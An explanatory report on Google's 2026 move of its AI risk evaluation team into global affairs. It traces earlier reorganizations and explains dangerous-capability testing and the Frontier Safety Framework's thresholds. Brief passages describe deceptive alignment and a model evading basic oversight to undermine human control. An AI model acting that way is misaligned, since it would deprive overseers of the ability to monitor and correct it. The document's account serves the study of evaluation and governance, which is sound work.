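# Google's August 2026 move of its AI risk evaluation team out of Google DeepMind

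## What the AI responsibility team does

Google's AI responsibility team tests new AI models for severe risks, such as giving someone real help with a chemical or biological weapon. In late August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving the team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, which develops its Gemini models, and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganization, according to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology trade publication DIGITIMES.

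Much of what the public knows about the move comes from that one newspaper story and its retellings. The story's reporter, Erin Woo, reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter. The Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a longer summary from a free-expression group.

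### Google DeepMind, Gemini and global affairs

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Brain, an AI group inside Google Research, Fortune (2023) reported. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave speed as the reason. Demis Hassabis was the merged lab's chief executive for its first years, but his title had changed by the time of the move. Google's *Featured authors* page lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. It lists Koray Kavukcuoglu as senior vice president for Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect.

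Gemini is the lab's main family of general-purpose models and also the name of Google's chatbot. The first version came out in late 2023 and could already work with video as well as text, as Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) noted. Each new version can do things the last one could not, so Google has to repeat its risk tests with every major release and sometimes invent new ones.

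Kent Walker, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor who joined Google in 2006, headed global affairs in August 2026. The press describes his organization's work as "lobbying and public policy," which is accurate but incomplete. Walker has led Google's advocacy on competition, content, copyright and privacy, and Google's *Kent Walker* profile says he oversees the company's engagement with governments. GASA's *Kent Walker*, a 2026 speaker biography from an anti-scam alliance, also puts content policy, legal work, risk and compliance under him, and Evidence Action's *Kent Walker* adds responsible innovation. Global affairs has also housed trust and safety, the group that fights abuse of Google's services, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Walker also chairs the company's AI Responsibility Council. The team's new colleagues therefore include lobbyists, compliance lawyers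 and people who catch misuse.

### Two lines of work

Helen King leads the AI responsibility team. Before the move, she was Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility. According to the lab's *Responsibility & Safety* page, she co-chairs its Responsibility and Safety Council with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. The council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published commitments on how it will develop AI. King therefore had a role in both testing models and internally reviewing what the lab does with them.

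According to all three summaries of the Journal's story, the team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. DIGITIMES adds that staff feared they would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats, among other risks. The other two summaries do not mention cybersecurity, so it is less certain that the team regularly works on it.

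Google DeepMind's job advertisements describe both kinds of work in more detail. Several come from a unit called Responsible Development & Innovation, or ReDI, which is probably part of the team that moved, judging by how closely their duties match.

Google DeepMind's *Chemist* advertisement sought someone for ReDI with a doctorate in synthetic organic chemistry and at least two years of subsequent experience. The chemist would measure how well a model gets past the "key bottlenecks" to making a chemical weapon: acquiring the precursors, carrying out the synthesis and turning the product into a weapon. The chemist would also consider what happens when someone combines a general model with a specialist one such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The role included briefing executives, "directly influencing deployment 'Go/No-Go' decisions". If the advertisement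 is accurate, the testers' findings affect whether a model is released.

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, CBRN* advertisement, with a deadline in October 2025, is for an engineer who would build the software for the tests, run them before each release and explain the results to decision-makers. The company's *Data Scientist, Responsible Development and Innovation* advertisement describes similar evaluation work across "established and emerging policy areas".

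ReDI advertised in late 2025 for a psychologist with a strong grasp of child development, according to Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist* advertisement. The job was to identify psychological risks in how advanced models interact with people, particularly children, drawing on fields such as attachment theory. The psychologist would write guidelines on healthy interaction and turn them into training data, evaluation protocols, metrics, and criteria for when a result counts as significant, all for model developers to use. This work differs from testing for hidden skills that a malicious person might exploit, because any harm would build up through ordinary use by people who mean no harm, perhaps over months. A test that lasts an afternoon could easily miss it.

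Gemini Safety, a separate team at Google DeepMind, includes a group that builds safeguards against severe risks, according to a Google DeepMind recruitment notice. Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that deals with extreme risks from possible future systems. Roughly, the AI responsibility team finds out what a model could help malicious users do, and Gemini Safety makes that help harder to get. Their work overlaps, though, since the CBRN engineer's duties also included resolving the risks that the tests found.

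### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. This is much narrower than testing whether the model is safe or well behaved. A polite and accurate chatbot may fail an evaluation that a rude and often wrong one passes easily, because accuracy is part of what makes a model useful to someone who wants to poison people.

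Testers begin by imagining how a particular kind of person could cause harm. This might be someone with some university chemistry and no access to a professional laboratory. The testers work out everything that person would have to do, from getting materials to using the finished product. The team needs chemists and biologists as well as programmers for this, because someone who has never had a synthesis fail will not know where the difficulties are.

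Next they look for the step where a model could make the most difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a route has only two steps, and that our imagined person has a 90% chance of managing the first and a 10% chance of managing the second. If the chances are independent, the person completes the route 9% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to only 10%, while one that increases the chance of managing the second step to 25% raises it to 22.5%. The evaluators could therefore learn almost nothing about danger from a test of the easy step, even if the model scored very well.

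Testers then try the model on stand-in tasks, since nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a nerve agent. They may give the model written questions and have experts grade the answers, ask it to find the fault in a harmless laboratory procedure, or watch people attempt a safe task that requires the same skills. The cheaper stand-ins tend to resemble the real task less. A model can do very well on an organic chemistry exam and still be of little use to someone whose reaction isn't working. Much of the disagreement about such evaluations is over how well a high score on a stand-in predicts how useful the model would be in the real task.

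The fourth step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may only mean that the model refused. Testers therefore prefer a version without those refusals, give it whatever tools a determined user might give it, try many wordings and allow repeated attempts. Repeated attempts alone can make success much more likely. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries (another invented figure) and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Whether that helps an attacker depends on whether they can tell a good answer from the bad ones, which testers can also study.

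Finally, testers compare the result with a threshold. Google sets out its thresholds for severe risks in its Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's published rules for testing its strongest models. The framework calls the main thresholds critical capability levels. Setting a threshold before seeing the score helps a great deal, because people who choose it afterwards tend to put it just above what the new model achieved.

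A high score on a stand-in task shows that the model has an ability that might matter in the world, but a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to elicit that ability. Outsiders usually cannot judge this from the score alone. They also need to know which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, and for how long.

### Measuring uplift

A model that can recite a dangerous fact adds little risk if the same fact is in every library. So evaluators care about uplift, or how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other available resources.

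In a hypothetical trial, 200 people without laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as the dangerous one. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use both the internet and the model. In the first group, 10 of the 100 people succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 in the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the success rate is two and a half times as high with the model.

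The model's measured effect depends heavily on what help the comparison group gets. If the first group had worked with no help, perhaps only 2 of its members would have succeeded, and the model would have seemed to add 23 points, although eight of those would have been due to the internet. A developer that wanted a small number could understate the model's effect by giving the first group an expert tutor that no real attacker would have.

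Uplift can be large as a ratio but small in absolute terms. A model that raises someone's chances of success from 0.1% to 0.25% multiplies them by 2.5 but adds only 0.15 percentage points. That uplift would hardly matter for most crimes, but it might for a weapon that could kill thousands, especially if many people are trying.

The number of participants also matters. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error puts the true uplift in the example between about 5 and 25 points. With 20 in each group and the same success rates, the range is roughly −8 to 38 points, so the testers could not rule out that the model made no difference. A small trial may therefore find "no significant uplift" even if the model does help. Good trials need money, weeks of work and a steady supply of volunteers, all of which are scarce before a release. This is one reason testers so often use written questions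 instead.

### Why testers need independence and access

Evaluators are independent when they can choose their questions, reach their findings and report them without pressure from the people the findings affect. The chemist's advertisement shows why this matters. If test results can stop a release, someone whose plans depend on the release has a reason to want particular results. A manager who would never ask a chemist to change a score might still give the testers one week instead of four, decline to pay for the larger trial, or prefer a stand-in on which models do badly. Every step described above requires judgment, and a series of small concessions can make a worrying result look reassuring without anyone lying.

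Access is the ability to use unreleased models, computing power and data, and to talk to the developers. Elicitation most obviously depends on it. A team that could use only the public version of Gemini would be testing its refusals along with the underlying model, and would finish too late to inform the release. Testers also need to talk to developers so that they learn of plans, such as connecting a model to laboratory software, early enough to prepare a test. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, members of the team worried that the move would reduce their access and their independence. Google maintained that the change would strengthen its safety work.

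An evaluator can have access to models without independence, or the reverse. An outside academic may be free to publish anything but never get to test an unreleased model. An engineer who works beside the developers may see everything but report to the person responsible for the launch. In April 2024, Google made the opposite move and put Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. *Building for our AI future* explained that this would bring them closer to where the models are built. The move made access easier, but it also put the testers in the same organization as the people whose models they tested. Global affairs does not build Gemini, so a team there is further from pressure from the developers. But global affairs does answer to governments for what Gemini can do, which makes an alarming test result awkward for the team's new colleagues.

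## Where Google placed its responsibility teams from 2018 to 2024

Before the August 2026 move, Google had already put one group of AI reviewers, Responsible Innovation, into global affairs. The group began checking projects against the AI Principles in 2018, joined a compliance office in global affairs in 2022 and lasted there less than two years. Google also reorganized its AI ethics researchers twice, in 2021 to calm a staff revolt and in 2024 to bring them closer to the people building Gemini.

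### The AI Principles and the first reviews

The AI Principles came out of a dispute over Google's work on Project Maven, a US military program for which it had developed AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

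In June Google published seven objectives for its AI, including avoiding unfair bias and being "built and tested for safety". It also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

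These rules mostly covered what Google would build and for whom, so they didn't fit the risks that the AI responsibility team later tested very well. A chatbot that is good at chemistry isn't a weapon, so the prohibition most likely to cover it was the one on overall harm, but it allowed Google to proceed if the company believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

Google founded the Responsible Innovation team in the same year to apply the Principles to real projects. It started with about half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Its leader, Jen Gennai, had run user research in trust and safety before joining the people writing the Principles, Gennai said in *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), an interview on Google's blog.

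Responsible Innovation made the first assessment of each case. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical questions, and a council of senior executives made the hardest decisions. Google reported that the process produced more than 100 reviews in its first six months. Most projects already fitted the Principles, but reviewers required changes to some. For example, they wanted research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading by computer) to state the model's limits clearly to discourage misuse. Google also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service for software developers.

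By 2021 the executives' council was called the Advanced Technology Review Council, and its rotating members were senior product, research and business executives. That year it considered large language models, the technology Google later used for Gemini. It allowed research to continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch such a model without a full AI Principles review.

Some product areas also had their own committees. At Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, four senior executives all had to agree before the company took on certain custom AI projects. They turned down many proposals for assessing people's creditworthiness, and Cloud then paused all custom work of that kind because the systems might treat people differently by race or gender.

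Google gave up business because of these decisions, so the process had some force. But executives made the final decisions, several of them ran the businesses that the reviews could delay, and Google chose which examples to publish. The reviews also seem to have depended partly on people volunteering for them. In 2021 Google "encouraged" all employees to engage with the process, and a year later it was offering teams office hours with experts before they planned a new application, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

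### The Ethical AI team after Timnit Gebru's departure

A separate group in Google's research organization, the Ethical AI team, studied similar questions. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led it. Gebru was best known for showing that facial recognition algorithms identified white people more accurately than Black people. The team's influence came largely from its publications, one of which led to the break with Google.

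In late 2020 Google executives demanded that Gebru retract a paper critical of the company's technology or remove its Google authors' names. In early December Gebru said Google had fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) gives both accounts and describes what followed. Members of the team criticized Google on Twitter, and two weeks later a group of the company's AI researchers sent management a long list of demands, including leadership changes. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its corporate network.

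On February 18, 2021, Google put its responsible AI researchers under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had recently worked on keeping Google's services reliable. *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021) describes her new "center of expertise" as part of Google Research. The center included the Ethical AI team, people working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language, and engineers who built fairness tools. Croak said the field had become polarized and that she wanted people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way".

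After the reorganization, Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, no longer oversaw the researchers. Their new manager, Croak, reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, with whom the researchers were in dispute. A few days after Gebru left, Croak had moderated a meeting at which researchers and members of the Black Googlers Network faced Dean and Kacholia.

The reorganisation did little to ease tensions at first. One member of the Ethical AI team complained of being among "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*. Google fired Mitchell the next day, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team had come to see as a key ally, resigned on April 6, according to BloombergQuint's *Google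 Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

By its own account, Google made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and it appointed human resources specialists to look at certain sensitive departures.

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would also double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding, without giving a timeline. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reported that some former members had seen little progress a year later. Google's own figures leave it unclear whether Croak's group reached 200. Its 2021 report described the group as "growing to 200 experts", while Jana put Croak's and Gennai's teams together at "more than 200" in March 2022. If Gennai's team had about 30 people then, as it did two years later, Croak's could have had as few as about 170. Google also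 said the group consolidated dozens of existing teams, so some of its growth may have been people changing managers.

The Gebru affair is relevant to the 2026 move because the Ethical AI team worked in the same organization as people building the technology it criticized. Members of the AI responsibility team later feared losing that closeness to developers, but it did not protect the Ethical AI team's freedom to publish.

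### Responsible Innovation moves into compliance

Responsible Innovation, which became known as RESIN, stayed intact through this period. Croak's group did research and built tools, while Gennai's wrote policy, ran the review process and made ethical assessments. RESIN's staff included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. The two groups often worked on the same case. For instance, when Google Translate researchers built a dataset for measuring gender bias, Gennai's reviewers recommended that they publish a structured description of how they had made and tested it, and Croak's group supplied the format.

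By 2022 a reviewer could approve a project, approve it with recommendations or call for a more thorough rework, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*. Google defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of *not* launching, such as when a medical tool might help specialists diagnose a disease. They approved most projects on condition that developers adopted their suggestions. LaMDA, a conversational model that preceded Gemini, went through eleven separate reviews.

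One review, for example, covered Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Reviewers worried that it would produce deepfakes, violent scenes and pornography, so at first Google blocked all pictures of people, even for employees testing the model. This disappointed the testers, especially since other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. The software worked well enough that Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

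Google still decided not to release Imagen at that point. Its tests suggested that the model favored lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes. The review therefore helped delay the model's release. But the evidence for relaxing the ban on people came from researchers who were trying to make the model more useful. Reviewers could ask for tests but relied on others to run at least some of them.

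In 2022 Google moved RESIN into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity for "more centralized governance across all Google ...", and called the move a sign that its approach was maturing. WIRED reported in January 2024, in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, that the office was part of global affairs and that some members of the team had feared the move would tilt their work toward protecting Google.

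That fear was reasonable. A compliance office exists mainly to keep a company within the law and out of trouble, whereas the AI Principles were about whether a product would harm other people. Both often lead to the same decision, because products that hurt people tend to bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The difference matters when a harm is legal, or when the people harmed are unlikely to trace it back to the company.

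Google's reports give the fear some support. In 2022 RESIN adopted a risk assessment method that drew on the compliance office's practices, and Google aligned it with upcoming American and European regulation. In 2023 the company was making its AI reviews part of enterprise risk management, the system a business uses to track threats to itself, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google checked early product designs against "known legal requirements, emerging legislation, standards, and our AI Principles". The Principles come last in that list, although the order may not reflect their priority.

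A more favorable reading is that lawmakers had begun to write rules about many of the harms RESIN already looked for, so a reviewer who followed the law more closely wasn't necessarily neglecting the public. A compliance office can also require people to submit to a review, which a team of ethicists relying on goodwill cannot do. In 2021 Google only encouraged employees to take part in AI Principles reviews. By 2023 it was conducting them for all its generative AI projects (those that produce text, pictures or other content).

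The number of reviews more than doubled in 2023, to over 500, or about ten a week. WIRED credited them to RESIN, while Google gave the figure for the company's AI Principles reviews in general. If RESIN's roughly 30 members had done all of them and nothing else, each review would have received about three weeks of one person's time. They had less than that, since they also wrote policy and trained employees. The total doesn't measure how strict the reviews were, and a company rushing to put generative AI into its products would have needed more of them anyway. The record shows that reviews became more common and more closely tied to legal compliance after the move. It is still unknown whether any particular review was more lenient as a result, as the staff had feared.

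### The split of January 2024

In January 2024 Google split RESIN and moved most of its staff to trust and safety, WIRED reported. Trust and safety was also part of global affairs, so the staff who moved changed managers but stayed within global affairs.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, probably gave the reason three months later, in an April memo that Google published. He wrote that the company had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing AI. He didn't name RESIN, but the timing and destination match RESIN's move. He wrote that the changes would make it clearer who was accountable and improve "the feedback loop between models, products, and users".

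Putting the reviewers there made some sense, because people who deal with fraud and harassment every day learn how users misuse a product, and reviewers could use that knowledge to predict misuse before a launch. The drawback is that ethics reviews then have to compete with emergencies for attention, and a team dealing with scammers today can easily put off reviewing a product due out next spring.

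Trust and safety also took over the public reporting on this work. In January 2023, Croak and Gennai's *Responsible AI* presented the annual account of how Google applied the Principles. Laurie Richardson, the vice president of trust and safety, signed Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024).

RESIN is the closest precedent for the 2026 move because its people went to the same part of the company and some of them had a similar worry about independence. Their work was different, though, because a principles reviewer can learn a lot from a product team's documents and from talking to its members, while a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on access to the unreleased model. RESIN's history is therefore better evidence of the risk to the AI responsibility team's independence than of the risk to its access.

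### The consolidation of April 2024

Pichai's April memo was mainly about speed. He wanted to "improve velocity and execution", and he brought all the teams that built AI models together in Google DeepMind. They had been split between it and Google Research, which kept computing systems (including quantum computers), basic work on machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

This would have left Google Research's Responsible AI teams in an organization that no longer built Google's largest models. Pichai moved them too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai gave no names or numbers, but the teams almost certainly included much of Croak's group, which had been Google Research's center for this work since 2021.

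Google thus had responsibility staff mainly in Google DeepMind, where they worked close to the models, and in trust and safety, where they dealt with products and the public. Pichai also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more "red team" testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both organizations would have had a part in that, and the memo left the boundary between them rather vague.

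Pichai ended by warning employees that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Six years earlier, a staff petition had helped bring about the AI Principles.

### Who later joined the AI responsibility team

Some of the people in these reorganizations may have belonged to the team that Google moved in 2026, but no public list of its members identifies them. Few probably came from RESIN, since most of its people went to trust and safety, while the AI responsibility team came from Google DeepMind. ReDI, the Google DeepMind unit that hired chemists and psychologists, has a similar name to Responsible Innovation, which is weak evidence of a connection. If the former RESIN reviewers stayed in trust and safety, the 2026 move made them colleagues of the AI responsibility team, whether or not they had been before.

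The team that Google moved in 2026 more likely came from the Responsible AI researchers who joined Google DeepMind in April 2024. But Croak's group had been aiming for 200 people, and the team that moved had about 90. Either only part of the group ended up in that team or many people had left by then.

The team's clearest link is to Google DeepMind's own staff. Helen King co-chaired the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind calls "longstanding". The council did much the same job for the lab as RESIN did for the rest of Google, so at least part of the team's work probably developed inside the lab.

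The kinds of work are easier to trace than the people who did it. In 2023, Google was already studying how chatbots affect their users. It tested Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, for situations where someone might mistake it for a human, and restricted how Bard could use personal pronouns about itself. It also worked with the polling company Gallup on how people's tendency to see chatbots as human affects how they use them. This work was an early version of the psychological research that the AI responsibility team did later.

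Testing for dangerous capabilities appears later in these documents. The reviews of 2018 to 2022 dealt mostly with bias, privacy, surveillance and offensive content. In its report for 2023, Google wrote that it had "begun to look ahead" to whether large models could help attackers develop cyber weapons. It was working out new ways to evaluate the largest Gemini model and had joined the UK's new Biosecurity Leadership Council. It had not yet published thresholds for when such a capability was too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

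## The rules for testing Gemini, 2024 to April 2026

Google DeepMind published its first thresholds for dangerous capabilities in May 2024, in version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. It has revised the framework three times since. Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, is the newest version Google DeepMind lists and was in force when Google moved the AI responsibility team. It covers testing in detail but is vague about who makes the decisions.

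### How the framework changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that speed up AI research, and models that could acquire the resources to keep copies of themselves running. The lab aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (a measure that combines size, data and better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. If a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the lab would pause the model's deployment or further development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

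The lab credited seven people with leading this work, including Helen King, the head of the team that later moved. It also thanked Kent Walker, the head of the organization that received the team, among the contributors. Both were therefore involved with the framework from the start.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published that February, extended the biological thresholds to all CBRN weapons and dropped the one for self-sustaining models. It recommended a level of security for each threshold and began to require a safety case for any model that reached a misuse threshold. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the lab has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new version also added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.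 But some promises became softer. The lab now intended to test its strongest models "regularly", and a response plan "may involve" a pause.

In September 2025, King co-wrote *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0. The new version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale use inside Google of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (Google DeepMind, 2025) dropped the sentence about putting development on hold, although further development of a model at a critical level still depended on adequate security.

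The lab also removed numbers from the thresholds. In version 1.0, a model could cross the lower threshold for AI research by, for example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was AI progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Since version 3.0, progress has only had to accelerate "substantially" from "historical rates". One cyber threshold had specified a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack, and the lab removed that figure too. The lab said it rewrote the thresholds because the old ones focused on what a model could do in isolation, while the new ones focus on how much harm it would add in the world. Added harm is closer to what people care about but harder to measure, and outsiders now have less to check Google's conclusions against.

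Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels and stronger security for models that reach a misuse threshold. It also added a longer account of the assessment process, a glossary and a short description of governance.

### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a critical capability level (CCL) as a level at which, without mitigations, "frontier AI models or systems may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The lab sets each CCL by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum capabilities it would need. A tracked capability level (TCL) is a lower threshold, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe levels of harm". The lab doesn't define "significant" or "severe" in terms of deaths, money or anything else, so the boundary between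 them is a matter of judgment.

| Area | Level | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | CCL: uplift level 1 | It gives people with low to medium resources uplift in Google's reference scenarios, with additional expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| CBRN | TCL: uplift | It gives the same people uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None specified |
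| Cyber | CCL: uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL: level 1 (exploratory) | It can change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in certain high-stakes contexts, and additional expected harm at severe scale is a reasonable result | 2+ |
| Machine-learning research | CCL: acceleration level 1 | Its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate | 3 |
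| Machine-learning research | CCL: automation level 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost | 4 |
| Misalignment | TCL: stealth and situational awareness | It understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without mitigations, Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |

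The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND, with higher levels meaning better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

For the misuse CCLs, the lab measures additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. This comparison is fairly strict, since a new Gemini model can reach the CBRN level even if an older chatbot already gives the same help.

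The acceleration level has become less useful as a warning. In version 1.0, a model reached the equivalent level if it "could" significantly accelerate AI research. Version 2.0 changed the wording to "can or has been used", and version 3.0 shortened this to "has been used". A model now reaches the level only after the acceleration has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold below it.

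Version 3.1 also moved stealth and situational awareness from Google DeepMind's higher category, the CCL, to its lower one, the TCL. The TCL has nearly the same wording as the CCL in versions 2.0 and 3.0. But the lab had called that CCL illustrative in version 3.0 and attached no rules to it for accepting risk. A model that reaches the TCL must undergo periodic risk assessments, including of how Google uses it internally. The practical requirements therefore became stricter, even though the capability is now in a lower category.

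### From early-warning test to release decision

Google DeepMind conducts what it calls a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. The assessment relies mainly on early-warning evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities and measure how close the model is to each CCL or TCL. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power. The lab also sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL, so that one model should trigger the alert before a later model reaches the CCL.

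If the model reaches no CCL or TCL, the lab considers its risk acceptable and can release it. If it reaches an alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the CCL and the lab draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if they decide that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the lab may change the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the lab change a threshold after its own model has reached it.

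A model that reaches a CCL may still be released. The lab first applies security mitigations to protect the weights, and deployment mitigations such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and checking users' identities. It then assesses the remaining risk, and for a CCL it adds a safety case. The lab can release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. For the machine-learning and misalignment levels, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. After a release, the lab watches for incidents and may revise its assessment.

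When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may take competing models into account. If another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, a new Gemini release adds less danger, so the lab may accept it more readily. The lab therefore compares a model with a world without AI when deciding whether it has reached a misuse CCL, but not when deciding whether to release it. This reasoning is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

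Later versions of a model don't automatically get a full assessment. Under version 3.0 of the rules, new capabilities or a material improvement in performance were enough to require one. Under version 3.1, the lab must also believe that the change could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The lab admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so it matters who does the analysis and who reviews it.

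### Who reviews the results

The governance section of version 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind says it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with clearly allocated responsibilities, "legal, compliance, and safety reviews", and ways to escalate a problem. The section doesn't name any council, executive or team. The framework as a whole doesn't mention the AI responsibility team or require evaluators to be independent of the people who develop the models, so Google could move the team without revising the framework.

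Version 2.0 was more specific. It said that when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan, and it gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the lab was applying the framework. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 did not name any of the three councils.

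The Responsibility and Safety Council, which King and Lila Ibrahim co-chair, is older than the framework. Besides its reviews, it advises research and product teams on the lab's "highest impact work", according to Google DeepMind. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) says that council members met before the first Gemini release in 2023 to learn about the coming safety evaluations so that they could interpret the results. King's two roles made the council well informed about the tests but also less of an outside check.

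The AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures, according to an April 2025 post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Neither council's public description includes a power to veto a release.

That power seems to belong to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The forum can presumably refuse a release too, but Google didn't say who sits on it, whether evaluators have a vote, or who settles disagreements. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on long-term opportunities and risks and has no stated role in individual launches.

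Google DeepMind has kept some of its testing separate from development. Its first technical report on the model family, *Gemini* (2023), describes "assurance evaluations" for governance and review, usually run by "a group outside of the model development team". These included tests for biological, cyber and persuasion risks, and the testers kept their datasets from the developers. The lab's model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes manual red teaming by specialists from outside the development team. These are good practices, but the framework doesn't require the lab to continue them.

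### What the tests found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) is the most complete public example of the process before the move. The lab tested the model under version 3.0 of the framework and concluded that it had reached no critical capability level, although it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

For CBRN risks, testers began with multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and particularly well on those about cloning. It showed no significant change on a virology lab troubleshooting test. Its answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they contained little that wasn't already on the web and lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. The uplift testers found was mostly in saved time.

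Experts also divided attack scenarios into stages and tried to get more help from the model at each stage than from the internet alone. They found minimal extra help in all four areas. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but, again, not very new. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks reported that the model saved time for trained people but gave minimal help to people with less training, and sometimes made them worse off. Other outsiders rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades from "minimal" to "catastrophic".

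None of these tests had people do laboratory work. To help fill that gap, Google DeepMind used preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical tasks relevant to a biological threat, using either AI models or only the internet. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the previous generation, so it gave only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. It was still useful evidence on whether written answers help people succeed at practical tasks.

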